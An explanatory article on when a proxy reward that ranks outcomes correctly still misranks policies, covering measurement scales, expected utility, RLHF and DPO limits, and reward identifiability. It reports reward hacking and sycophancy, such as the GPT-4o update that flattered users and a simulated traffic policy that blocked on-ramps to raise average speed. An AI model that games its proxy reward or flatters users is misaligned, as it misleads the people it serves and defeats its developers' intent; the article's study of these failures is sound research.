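# Which rankings a proxy reward must preserve for optimization to stay safe

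## Proxy rewards, scales of measurement and four meanings of "safe"

A proxy reward is a score that developers use to train an AI system when they cannot write down or measure what they actually want. The true reward is the score that would express what they want. Developers optimize the proxy and rely on it agreeing closely enough with the true reward. The most natural standard of agreement is that the proxy ranks one result above another whenever the true reward does. Whether raising a proxy that meets this standard also raises the true reward depends on what the proxy ranks (single outcomes, gambles over outcomes, or whole ways of behaving), how the training method uses the scores, and where the proxy's remaining errors lie.

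Exam marks are a proxy for understanding. A student who knows a subject is normally more able to pass exams in it, but a student with a strong enough incentive may cheat, which raises the mark without improving understanding. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

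A similar failure occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, though some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

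### Policies, returns and values

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, it gives the probability of each response to each prompt. The return is the sum of the rewards over one run, usually with later rewards discounted, so a run with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … has the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1.

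Chance affects both a policy's choices and their results, so one policy can produce many different returns. The policy's value is its expected return, which is the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities. A policy that earns 10 half the time and 0 otherwise has a value of 5. Sorting policies by value gives the policy ordering.

There is another way to write the same quantity, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use throughout. Let F(s, a) be the policy's visit count for action a in state s, meaning the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes this action there. With R(s, a) as the reward for doing so, the value is

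J = Σ F(s, a) · R(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. The rewards enter this sum as plain numbers, so their sizes affect the result as well as their order.

Reinforcement learning on a language model usually starts from a reference policy π₀, typically a model already trained to imitate good responses, and many methods keep the trained policy π close to it. KL regularization does this by subtracting from the proxy value a penalty proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a single prompt, the divergence is the sum of π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over all responses y. It is zero when the two policies are identical. If the reference policy gives two responses a probability of 50% each and training shifts them to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37 in natural logarithms.

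Best-of-n sampling leaves the model itself alone. It draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

### What the numbers on a scale represent

Whether order is enough depends on what the numbers in a reward mean. Psychologists debated this kind of question long before language models existed. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation can be measured. Its 19 members never agreed, mainly because they disagreed about what "measurement" meant. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) proposed resolving this by defining measurement as any assignment of numerals to things according to a rule, with different rules producing different kinds of scale. The kind of scale depends on how far the numbers could be changed and remain useful for the same purpose.

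Suppose that an annotator ranks three responses as poor, fair and good. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent that judgment, and so do 1, 2 and 100, because the annotator has said nothing about the distances. A change of the numbers that keeps everything the scale is meant to represent is an admissible transformation. Apart from nominal scales, on which numbers are mere labels (like those on football shirts), Stevens distinguished three types:

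| Scale | What the numbers carry | Admissible transformations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Any strictly increasing function | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and the relative size of differences | x → ax + b, with a > 0 | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | All of this, and ratios of the values themselves | x → ax, with a > 0 | Length, weight |

The more information a scale's values carry, the fewer ways there are to change them without losing any of it. By Stevens's quick test, a scale that still serves its purpose after all its values are squared or cubed is not even an interval scale.

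Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, turned this into a rule about statements. They call a numerical statement meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the numbers in it. (They concede in a footnote that one could treat this as only a necessary condition and require more.) For example, the statement that today's maximum temperature is 1.10 times yesterday's is true if the temperatures are 110 and 100 degrees Fahrenheit. In Celsius the same two days are 43.3 and 37.8 degrees, so the ratio is 1.15 and the statement is false. Ratios of differences stay the same. If three successive days reach 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius, because the shift b cancels in each difference and the factor a cancels in the ratio.

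Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, warns that the gap between a policy's proxy value and its true value depends on the proxy's units and zero point, so we can't compare these gaps across unrelated benchmarks without calibration.

### Medians keep their order and means can lose it

Policies A and B each give one of three responses with equal probability. The left half of the table shows the responses' scores, and the right half shows the squares of those scores. Squaring is strictly increasing for positive numbers, so every response keeps its rank among the six.

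| Policy | Scores | Median | Mean | Squared scores | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 5 | 16, 25, 36 | 25 | 25.7 |
| B | 2, 4, 8 | 4 | 4.7 | 4, 16, 64 | 16 | 28 |

By the median, A is ahead both times. By the mean, A is ahead on the original scores and B on the squared ones.

The median is safe here because a strictly increasing relabelling leaves the middle response in the middle. The mean depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Squaring stretches the distance between 6 and 8 from 2 to 28, but the distance between 2 and 4 only from 2 to 12, so B's one excellent response now outweighs its poor one. A change of the form ax + b, with a > 0, keeps the larger mean larger because it sends every mean m to am + b. With 10x + 3, for instance, A has a mean of 53 and B of 49.7. Suppes and Zinnes work through the general case with temperatures. In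 their example, the statement that January was warmer on average than February is meaningful if temperature is measured on an interval scale, but not if it is measured on an ordinal scale.

Stevens thought that banning means on ordinal data would serve no good purpose, since researchers often got fruitful results from them. He said only that such means are in error to the extent that the steps of the scale are unequal. Statisticians have criticized his classification for decades. Velleman and Wilkinson argue in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that its users ignore the old criticisms and much of modern data analysis. This dispute is about which statistics an analyst may apply to which data, so it does not affect the flip in the table, which is arithmetic.

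This matters for AI training because reinforcement learning seeks the policy with the highest value, and a policy's value is its expected return, which is an average of scores. Suppose the left half of the table is the true reward and the right half is the proxy. The proxy ranks all six responses correctly, including ties, but a developer who chooses between the two policies by proxy value still picks B, which is worse under the true reward.

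### Four things "safe" can mean

People who ask whether a proxy is safe to optimize may have different guarantees in mind. Suppose a training run starts from a reference policy and passes through three more, with the proxy value rising at every step. The true values of the four policies, in order, are 50, 60, 70 and 55. The best available policy has a true value of 90 and the worst has 10. Whether the proxy is safe in this example depends on which guarantee they mean.

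The proxy is not safe if "safe" means *no reversals*. Under this definition, a proxy is safe for a given set of policies if no policy in the set has a higher proxy value but a lower true value than another. The last two policies of the run are such a pair. Skalse and colleagues call two rewards without any reversals unhackable. Their condition covers every pair of policies in the set, including pairs that no training run would visit, because nobody can reliably predict which policies an optimizer will pass through or when it will suddenly find one that scores much better. The condition permits ties, so a proxy that gives every policy the same score passes even though it provides no guidance.

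A weaker requirement is *no decline along the path*, which means that the true value never drops from one policy to the next as the optimizer runs. The run above fails at its last step, where the true value falls from 70 to 55 while the proxy value still rises. Researchers call this pattern overoptimization. If there are no reversals and each step strictly raises the proxy, the true value cannot decline. But a run without a decline doesn't show that there are no reversals, because a different optimizer may take another path under the same proxy and encounter one.

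Karwowski and colleagues measure the decline as the distance from the highest true value on the path to the true value at its end, here 15, and they propose stopping training before the decline begins. Their measure is slightly less strict than the demand itself, because a run that fell from 50 to 45 and then rose to 80 would have a measured drop of zero.

*No net loss* requires the final policy to be no worse than the one training started from. The example passes this test, since 55 is more than 50. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this comparison, because if optimizing the proxy yields less true reward than the reference policy, the designer may as well have kept the reference policy. One of the paper's cases is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward is the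 negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed, which goes with shorter commutes when people drive as they usually do. The policy that maximized average speed used the autonomous cars to block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward fell from about −2,300 under the reference policy to about −57,000.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the same threshold and describes it as less strict than the definition of Skalse and colleagues. How much protection it gives depends on the reference policy, because a policy that barely beats a poor reference still passes.

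All three demands compare expected true rewards, which are means, so they assume that the true reward is measured on at least an interval scale. If the designers can only rank outcomes, there may be no definite answer to whether the demands are met. For example, if training moves from policy A in the table to policy B, the expected true reward falls on the original scores but rises on the squared scores, and the designers cannot tell from a ranking of the responses alone which set of scores is right.

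The remaining sense of "safe" is *bounded regret*. Regret is the true value lost by using one policy instead of a better one, usually the best available. In the example it is 90 − 55 = 35. Whether 35 is acceptable is a matter of choice, and doubling all the rewards doubles the regret, so a bound needs a fixed scale. Karwowski and colleagues rescale returns in their experiments so that the worst policy has the value 0 and the best has the value 1. On that scale the regret is 35/80, or about 0.44, whatever the original units were.

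Neither of the last two guarantees implies the other. A run can improve on a bad starting policy and remain far from the best one, and a run that starts near the best policy can get slightly worse and still have small regret.

Theorems bound regret from both above and below. Karwowski and colleagues treat the true reward and the proxy as vectors of length 1 with an angle θ between them, and assume the optimizer always moves in the direction of steepest proxy gain. The regret of its final policy is at most the diameter of the set of achievable visit counts, minus cos θ times the distance between the visit counts of the first and last policies. When θ is a right angle, the bound is just the diameter, which holds for any two policies whatever the proxy. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a lower bound. For every method of learning a policy from a fixed dataset, some true reward within the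 paper's assumptions forces at least a certain amount of regret. Part of that regret shrinks as the data grow, but the rest comes from the mismatch between the true reward and the reward functions available to the learner, and no amount of data removes it.

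## Why ranking outcomes correctly does not rank gambles correctly

A policy is a gamble over outcomes because chance affects both its choices and their results. Training compares policies, so the proxy has to rank gambles, and ranking every outcome correctly guarantees the correct order for only some pairs of gambles.

### What the sizes of the numbers represent

Economists had this argument about human preferences in the early 20th century. As the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, ordinalists such as Vilfredo Pareto held that choices are the only secure evidence of what people want. On this view, utility, a number that represents how much someone wants an outcome, is meaningful only for ranking outcomes. If the ordinalists were right, maximizing expected utility would make no sense, because the result would often depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

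Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that people's choices under uncertainty reveal more than the order in which they rank outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. Suppose that someone prefers A to B and B to C. We can give A the utility 1 and C the utility 0, since the unit and the zero point are arbitrary. We then offer her a choice between B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, and vary p until she is indifferent. The gamble's expected utility is p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p, so B has the utility p. If B's utility is 0.9, she will give up a certain B for a chance at A only if the risk of getting C is below 10%.

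The method works only if her preferences meet five conditions:

- *Completeness:* she can compare any two gambles.
- *Transitivity:* her preferences do not run in circles.
- *Continuity:* if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B (though worse than A), and another is worse than B (though better than C).
- *Independence:* replacing one prize in a gamble with something at least as good never makes the gamble worse.
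- *Reduction:* only the final probabilities matter, not the number of stages in the gamble.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem states that preferences meet these conditions if and only if they rank all gambles by the expected value of some utility function. This function is unique up to multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, so utility is on an interval scale. Not all preferences meet the conditions. Someone who refuses even the smallest risk of a catastrophe, whatever she could gain, violates continuity, so no such utility function represents her preferences.

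The uniqueness part explains why an increasing relabelling can do harm. The certain B and the gamble are equally good at the break-even probability

p* = (u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)).

Changing every utility u to au + b, with a > 0, does not change the break-even probability p*, because p* is a ratio of utility differences. Any other strictly increasing relabelling changes p* for at least one trio of outcomes, because if every p* stayed the same, plotting the new utilities against the old ones would give a straight line. For that trio, the choice between B and the gamble reverses at any probability between the old p* and the new one.

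### A certain outcome against a gamble

Suppose outcomes A, B and C have true rewards of 10, 9 and 0 and proxy rewards of 10, 1 and 0, so both rewards rank the outcomes in the same order. One policy always produces B, and another produces A with probability p and C otherwise. The first policy has a true value of 9 and a proxy value of 1, while the second has an expected value of 10p under both rewards. The gamble therefore has the higher value under the proxy when p exceeds 0.1, but under the true reward only when p exceeds 0.9.

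| Probability of A | Change in proxy value from taking the gamble | Change in true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −8.5 |
| 0.11 | +0.1 | −7.9 |
| 0.50 | +4 | −4 |
| 0.89 | +7.9 | −0.1 |
| 0.95 | +8.5 | +0.5 |

At p = 0.5, the proxy value rises from 1 to 5 while the true value falls from 9 to 5. The harm is greatest where the proxy gain is smallest, so a developer can't assume that an optimizer does little damage when it makes only small proxy gains.

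Another way to write the expected reward shows where the sizes come in:

E[u] = u(C) + P(B or better) · (u(B) − u(C)) + P(A) · (u(A) − u(B)).

Each step up the ranking adds to the expected reward its size times the probability of getting at least that far. Taking the gamble lowers the chance of B or better from 1 to p and raises the chance of A from 0 to p. Under the true reward, the step up to B is worth 9 and the step from B to A is worth 1, and the proxy swaps these values.

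The same reversal occurs when rewards accumulate over time. *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) gives an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, a cautious action earns a small reward and stays there. A bold action earns a big reward but has a 50% chance of leading to the second state, where the agent earns nothing for one step before returning. If the big, small and zero rewards are 2, 1 and 0, always being bold is worth 3.2 and always being cautious is worth 2. If they are 10, 9 and 0, always being bold is worth 16 and always being cautious is worth 18.

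Discounted visit counts explain the flip. The cautious policy has a count of 2 for the small reward. The bold policy has a count of 1.6 for the big reward and 0.4 for nothing, so it is equivalent to a gamble with an 80% chance of the big reward. The bold policy is better only if the small reward is worth less than 80% of the big one.

### Trading one prompt off against another

A language model also has to answer many prompts, and improving its answers to some may worsen its answers to others. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and each has a good and a bad response. The good response has a higher true reward than the bad one, by 1 on the first prompt and by 10 on the second. The proxy also ranks the good response higher on both prompts, but by 10 on the first and by 1 on the second. If the model can answer only one prompt well, optimizing the proxy favors the first, which gains 1 in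 true reward instead of 10.

This failure can occur without any gamble between good and bad responses. Up to a shift, the proxy is the true reward multiplied by 10 on the first prompt and divided by 10 on the second, so on either prompt alone it would rank even gambles correctly. It fails across the two prompts because its units differ between them. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that two rewards rank all language models identically exactly when one is the other times a positive number that is the same for every prompt, plus a shift that may differ from prompt to prompt. The shifts don't affect the ranking because every model has to answer every prompt and so receives all of them.

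They also prove that no training method can make up for the missing information if its only data are comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Suppose one model is better on one prompt and a second model is better on another. Two developers agree about which response is better on every prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They supply the same comparisons, so the method returns the same model to both, and that model is the wrong choice for one of them. In the paper's illustration, one model is better on two of three prompts through small improvements worth 0.2 each, while the other corrects a critical medical error worth 100.

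A common approach is to infer how much better one response is than another from how often people choose it. But annotators would almost always prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake, and would almost always prefer accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. The frequencies are about the same, even though the choice between the medical answers matters much more.

To measure the strength of preferences directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected over 25,000 judgments. They then compared direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model, with a version that uses the amounts. In one test, the candidate models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could judge each model as a whole. DPO favored the model that annotators preferred in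 83% of 401 cases, and the modified version did so in 90%. In this small setting, knowing which response annotators preferred, without knowing by how much, was therefore usually enough to identify the preferred model.

In a larger training run, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often, 51.1% for DPO and 51.6% for the modified version. When the researchers weighted each case by the amount annotators said they would pay, the figures were 52.8% and 56.7%. DPO did better on differences of style. The amounts were hypothetical, but they contained information that a count of wins leaves out.

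*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that the loss can be large even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. The paper treats a trained model as a set of strategies plus a rule for choosing among them, and assumes that the rule cannot tell all queries apart. For example, a model might have to handle three queries with a single strategy. On each of the first two, strategy X is worth 1, Z is worth 0.9 and Y is worth 0. On the third, Y is worth 1, Z is worth 0.5 and X is worth 0. Z is the best choice, with a total of 2.3, compared with 2 for X and 1 for Y.

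Now suppose that on each query the best strategy gets 2 points, the next gets 1 and the worst gets 0. X wins with 4 points, while Z gets 3 and Y gets 2. Z loses because it is never the best strategy on any query, although it is always a decent one. Earlier research found that this voting rule, the Borda count, is equivalent to standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons and then optimize it.

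Zhao and colleagues suggest that backtracking, in which a model rechecks and revises its reasoning, is a strategy like Z because it helps on hard problems and wastes time on easy ones. They collected pairs of correct answers to 50 questions, one answer with backtracking and one without. A language model standing in for a human annotator preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. This supports the claim about individual comparisons, but it doesn't measure how much reasoning ability a model would lose through RLHF.

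Their general theorem covers every training method that uses only comparisons. If the model has m strategies and there are far more possible queries than it can distinguish, then for some true reward the best attainable model scores higher than the trained one by a factor of at least order √m. This is a worst case. Numerical ratings can keep the factor below a constant, and a number of ratings that grows only as (log m)² is enough.

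### When the order of outcomes is enough

A rank-preserving proxy scores one outcome above another whenever the true reward does. Such a proxy is sufficient if the optimizer can pick any outcome with certainty, separately in each situation. For any prompt, the response with the highest proxy score then also has the highest true reward, because a response with a higher true reward would have a higher proxy score too. Picking that response for every prompt gives the best policy, whatever the relative importance of the prompts.

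Both parts of the condition often fail in practice. A language model uses the same weights for all prompts, so it cannot adjust each response separately, and KL-regularized training keeps some probability on responses other than the best one. Chance in the environment can also prevent a policy from guaranteeing an outcome. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that error-free comparisons of whole runs reveal only their order, which is not enough in stochastic environments. Preferences between gambles over runs would also reveal the relative sizes of the differences between runs.

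Order is also enough when there are only two levels of reward, such as success and failure, and the same two levels apply in every situation. Weng proves that if rewards are either zero or one other value, replacing that value with any other of the same sign leaves the optimal policies unchanged. With a third level, order is no longer enough, because the optimal policy can depend on how close the middle reward is to each of the other two.

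Some policies can be compared without knowing the sizes of the scores, even when the ranking has many levels. If one policy has at least as high a chance as another of reaching each level, it has at least as high a value under any scores that respect the order, because every term in the formula for E[u] is at least as large for that policy. Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. If each policy has a higher chance than the other of reaching some level, as with the certain B and the gamble, then some scores with the right order give one policy the higher value and some give the other the higher value. Weng points out that dominance generally leaves many pairs of policies unranked.

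### Objectives that use only order

Developers could replace expected reward with a criterion that depends only on the order of outcomes, such as the median or another quantile. A policy's 10% quantile is the outcome at which about 10% of runs are no better and 90% are no worse. If a proxy orders outcomes exactly as the true reward does, including ties, then both rank all policies the same way by this quantile.

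Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016), in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, give a method for finding policies that optimize a quantile. The algorithm picks a threshold outcome and finds the policy with the best chance of reaching it. It then raises the threshold if that chance is high enough, lowers it otherwise, and repeats until the threshold settles. Quantiles are already common in industry. Value-at-risk, a standard measure in finance, is a quantile, and Amazon has reported optimizing the 99.9% quantile for its cloud services.

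In the example with A, B and C, maximizing the median means taking the gamble when p exceeds 0.5. Maximizing the 10% quantile means taking it when p exceeds 0.9, which happens to be the correct threshold for true rewards of 10, 9 and 0. If the true rewards were 10, 1 and 0, the gamble would be worth taking when p exceeds 0.1, but the quantile's threshold would still be 0.9. Choosing a quantile sets the same break-even probability for any three outcomes, however good or bad the middle one is.

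A quantile also ignores how bad the outcomes below it are. A policy that causes a disaster in 9% of runs can have the same 10% quantile as one that gives a slightly disappointing answer in 9% of runs. In *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes*, Weng counts insensitivity to extreme values as an advantage because small errors in ranking those values do not affect the choice of policy. That is reasonable for response times on a website, but much less so where rare disasters account for most of the harm.

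Using the median also creates technical problems. The median of a coin flip between two policies is not the average of their medians, so the linear methods that work for expected reward no longer apply directly. The best plan can also change partway through a run. Once a run has passed the threshold, aiming higher has no benefit under the original plan, but replanning at that point would set a new threshold.

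Another candidate is the probability of doing at least as well as a reference, such as an outcome drawn from an existing policy. This too requires only a ranking of outcomes, but Weng notes that it is formally equivalent to maximizing expected reward, with each outcome's reward equal to the share of reference outcomes that are no better than it. The reference therefore determines how far apart the rewards are. If the reference yields B nine times as often as A, the break-even probability in the example is 0.9. If it yields A nine times as often as B, the break-even probability is 0.1. Weng concedes that choosing a reference is now the difficulty, in place of setting rewards.

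Win probability does not depend on the margin of victory. In the two-prompt example, if the reference always gives the bad response and only strict wins count, a good response counts as one win on either prompt. The objective therefore gives the same value to a true gain of 1 and a true gain of 10.

Without a fixed reference, win probabilities can also form a cycle. Suppose three policies each produce one of three outcomes with equal probability. The outcomes rank 2, 4 and 9 for the first policy, 1, 6 and 8 for the second, and 3, 5 and 7 for the third, where higher is better. The first policy beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. Nash learning from human feedback handles such cycles by looking for a policy, possibly a random mixture, that no other policy beats more than half the time.

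Nash learning has a guarantee for average utility when users have different preferences. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) model each user's choices as noisy, with β measuring how sharply they respond to differences in utility, and compare each method's average utility with the best achievable. In the worst case, Nash learning falls short by a factor of about β/2, which is the best possible for any method, while RLHF and DPO fall short by a factor of at least about β. So even under the best method, the policy that wins pairwise contests can have much lower average utility than the best achievable.

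### Optimization defined by order alone

Optimization can be defined without rewards: a process optimizes if it reliably moves the world to states that are higher in some ordering. This definition is broad enough to include evolution, or a gas spreading through a container if the ordering ranks states by entropy. It avoids the need to justify a reward function, but it has the same problem once chance is involved, because an ordering of states does not always determine how to rank gambles over those states.

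Suppose one agent reaches the best state half the time and the third-best state otherwise. Another reaches the second-best state 99% of the time and the fourth-best 1% of the time. The first is more likely to reach the best state, but the second is more likely to reach at least the second-best, so the ordering of states alone does not determine which agent is the better optimizer.

A possible fix is to score each state by how surprising it is. If a reference process has probability q of reaching a state at least as good, the state counts for −log₂ q bits of optimization. With four states that are equally likely under the reference, the first agent averages 1.21 bits and the second 0.99. But if the reference reaches the four states with probabilities of 50%, 10%, 30% and 10%, from best to worst, the first agent averages 0.58 bits and the second 0.73. Which agent scores higher again depends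 on the reference, and maximizing average bits is still maximizing an expected reward, with the bits as the reward.

A similar problem arises even without chance when a process passes through many states over time. We can use an ordering of those states to find positions such as the worst, the median or the best, but not an average. Numbering the states 0, 1, 2 and so on in ranked order would let us calculate an average, but we would be assuming without justification that adjacent states always differ equally in value.

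One reply is that only the final state needs ranking. If it matters that something happened earlier, the final state can include a memory or record of it. This removes the need to average over time when a process has a natural end point, but not when it runs forever. It also leaves the two agents unranked when the final state is uncertain. Another reply is to combine a quantile with a chosen window of time and accept that a high quantile rewards agents that hit a peak once, while a low one rewards agents that keep conditions from getting worse.

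## Changes to a reward that keep the ranking of policies, and the data that can reveal it

A proxy can rank every outcome correctly and still misrank policies. It can also score single steps in almost entirely the wrong order and still rank every policy correctly, because a policy's value depends only on the average discounted sum of its rewards. Developers who learn a reward from data therefore only need to narrow it down to a set of rewards with the same policy ordering, rather than recover it exactly.

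### Three changes that leave the policy ordering intact

Suppose an agent travels from Start to End. It can take a detour, which always leads to Middle, or a shortcut, which leads to End 80% of the time and otherwise to Middle. From Middle it continues to End, where the run stops. The agent earns 2 for the detour, 4 for the shortcut wherever it leads, and 3 for the step from Middle to End. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the detour is worth 2 + 0.9 · 3 = 4.7, and the shortcut is worth 4 + 0.2 · 0.9 · 3 = 4.54.

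| | Original | Scaled | Shaped | Redistributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour, Start to Middle | 2 | 4 | 11 | 2 |
| Shortcut, Start to End (80%) | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Shortcut, Start to Middle (20%) | 4 | 8 | 13 | 20 |
| Last step, Middle to End | 3 | 6 | −7 | 3 |
| **Value of the detour** | 4.7 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| **Value of the shortcut** | 4.54 | 9.08 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number, here 2. Every policy's value doubles, so the order stays the same.

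Potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, moves reward from one step of a run to another. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, with zero for states where the run stops. It then changes the reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the additions sum to

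(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Every potential except the first is added once and subtracted once, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. All runs from the same starting state therefore lose the same amount. In the table, Middle has a potential of 10 and the other states have 0, so each step into Middle gains 9 and the step out of it loses 10. The first step of the detour used to earn less than the last step and now earns 18 more than it, but both policies keep their values.

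Some changes look just as harmless but alter the ranking. If a developer subtracts 1 from the reward at every step to encourage speed, the detour is worth 2.8 and the shortcut 3.36, which reverses their order. This happens because the detour always takes two steps and so incurs the penalty twice. If the penalty continued forever after End, every run would lose 10 in total and the order would not change. That version is potential shaping with the same potential in every state.

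Redistribution over next states changes an action's reward for each possible next state but keeps its average reward the same. The sum of τ(s′ | s, a) · R(s, a, s′) over all next states s′ must stay the same for every state s and action a, where τ(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in s′. In the last column, the reward is 0 when the shortcut works and 20 when the agent slips, so the average is still 0.8 · 0 + 0.2 · 20 = 4. A policy controls how often the agent takes the shortcut but not where the shortcut leads, so the policy's value stays the same. A transition that never happens can have any reward.

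### Why there are no others

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for fixed transition probabilities and a fixed discount factor, two rewards rank policies the same way if and only if some combination of scaling, potential shaping and redistribution turns one into the other.

No other changes to the reward keep the ranking of policies. Suppose the rewards R₁ and R₂ rank all policies the same way. A policy's value under each reward is linear in its visit counts, so the uniqueness result for von Neumann-Morgenstern utility applies: every policy's value under R₂ equals a × (its value under R₁) + b, for some constants a > 0 and b. The leftover reward R₂ − aR₁ must therefore give every policy the same value. This requires that no action is better than another in any state the agent can reach, so each such state has a value V(s) that does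 not depend on what the agent does. Averaged over next states s′, the leftover reward for an action is then V(s) minus γ times the average V(s′). This is potential shaping with Φ = −V, up to a redistribution over next states.

Most of the numbers in a reward are therefore irrelevant to the ranking. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward R(s, a, s′) has 400 numbers. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a general formula for how many dimensions remain once we ignore shaping and redistribution, which comes to 30 in this case. Ignoring scaling removes one more.

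### Keeping only the best policies

Far more changes are possible if only the optimal policies have to stay the same. We can choose any number Ψ(s) for each state, and then set the rewards so that the average of R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) equals Ψ(s) for every action that was optimal before and is smaller for every other action. Ψ(s) is then the optimal value of s, and the same actions as before achieve it. The other actions can fall short by any amount, so they can be ranked in any order.

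Suppose the agent at Start can also give up, which takes it straight to End and gives a reward of 1. The true values of the detour and the shortcut are 4.7 and 4.54. A proxy that assigns 4.6 to giving up and −100 to the shortcut still ranks the detour highest, so an optimizer that finds the detour does no harm. But if the optimizer has not yet found the detour, it will switch from the shortcut to giving up, and the true value will drop from 4.54 to 1.

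A partly trained system therefore needs a proxy that preserves the whole ordering of policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by Skalse and colleagues, notes that many reinforcement learning algorithms are not guaranteed to find a best policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies. KL regularization is another reason, because it deliberately keeps the trained policy short of the optimum. Preserving only the optimal policies is not enough to preserve this ordering, since Skalse and Abate show that two rewards can have the same optimal policies but order policies differently in every environment except those with only one state and two actions.

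### When data are sufficient for a use

To decide whether a kind of data is good enough, Skalse and colleagues group rewards by their effect on something that depends on the reward, such as a dataset or a trained policy. Two rewards belong to the same group exactly when they would produce the same dataset or the same policy. This grouping is called an invariance partition. The partition for a data source shows which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data, and the partition for a use of the reward shows which differences between rewards have no effect on the result.

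Data are sufficient for a use if every reward that fits the data gives the same result in that use. If f(R) is the data that a reward R would generate and g(R) is the result of using R, then the data are sufficient when f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂) for all rewards R₁ and R₂.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward from the behavior of someone who is pursuing it. If a flawless expert shows every optimal action in every state, her demonstrations are enough to find the optimal policies but reveal little about how the others rank. An expert who makes mistakes can reveal more. Suppose she chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the best expected return available after that action and β measures how reliably she picks better actions. The more expected return a mistake loses, the less often she makes it. With unlimited data and a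 known β, her behavior reveals the reward up to shaping and redistribution, which is enough to rank all policies in the same environment.

No analysis can resolve ambiguities in the data about the reward, because anything computed from the data is at least as ambiguous. A second data source can help if it has different ambiguities. For example, the expected return after each action determines the reward up to redistribution and rules out shaping. The exact returns of complete runs rule out redistribution between transitions that can occur but leave some shaping possible. Together, they narrow down the reward further than either does alone.

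### What comparisons reveal

Most reward models for language models learn from comparisons. Skalse and colleagues prove theorems about what unlimited comparisons would reveal. They distinguish complete runs from fragments, which can be any stretch of a run, including a single step or no steps.

| Data | Changes that the data cannot detect | Enough to rank policies in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
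| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least scaling; at most any increasing relabelling that keeps zero at zero | Depends on the environment |
| Error-free comparisons of complete runs | At least scaling and shaping; the full list is unknown | Not in general |
| Comparisons of fragments with Boltzmann noise | None | Yes |
| Comparisons of complete runs with Boltzmann noise | Shaping | Yes |
| Preferences between gambles over complete runs | Scaling and shaping | Yes |

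The table omits rewards for transitions that can never occur in the data. In the table, "shaping" means shaping with the same potential in all starting states, because the annotators also compare runs that start in different states.

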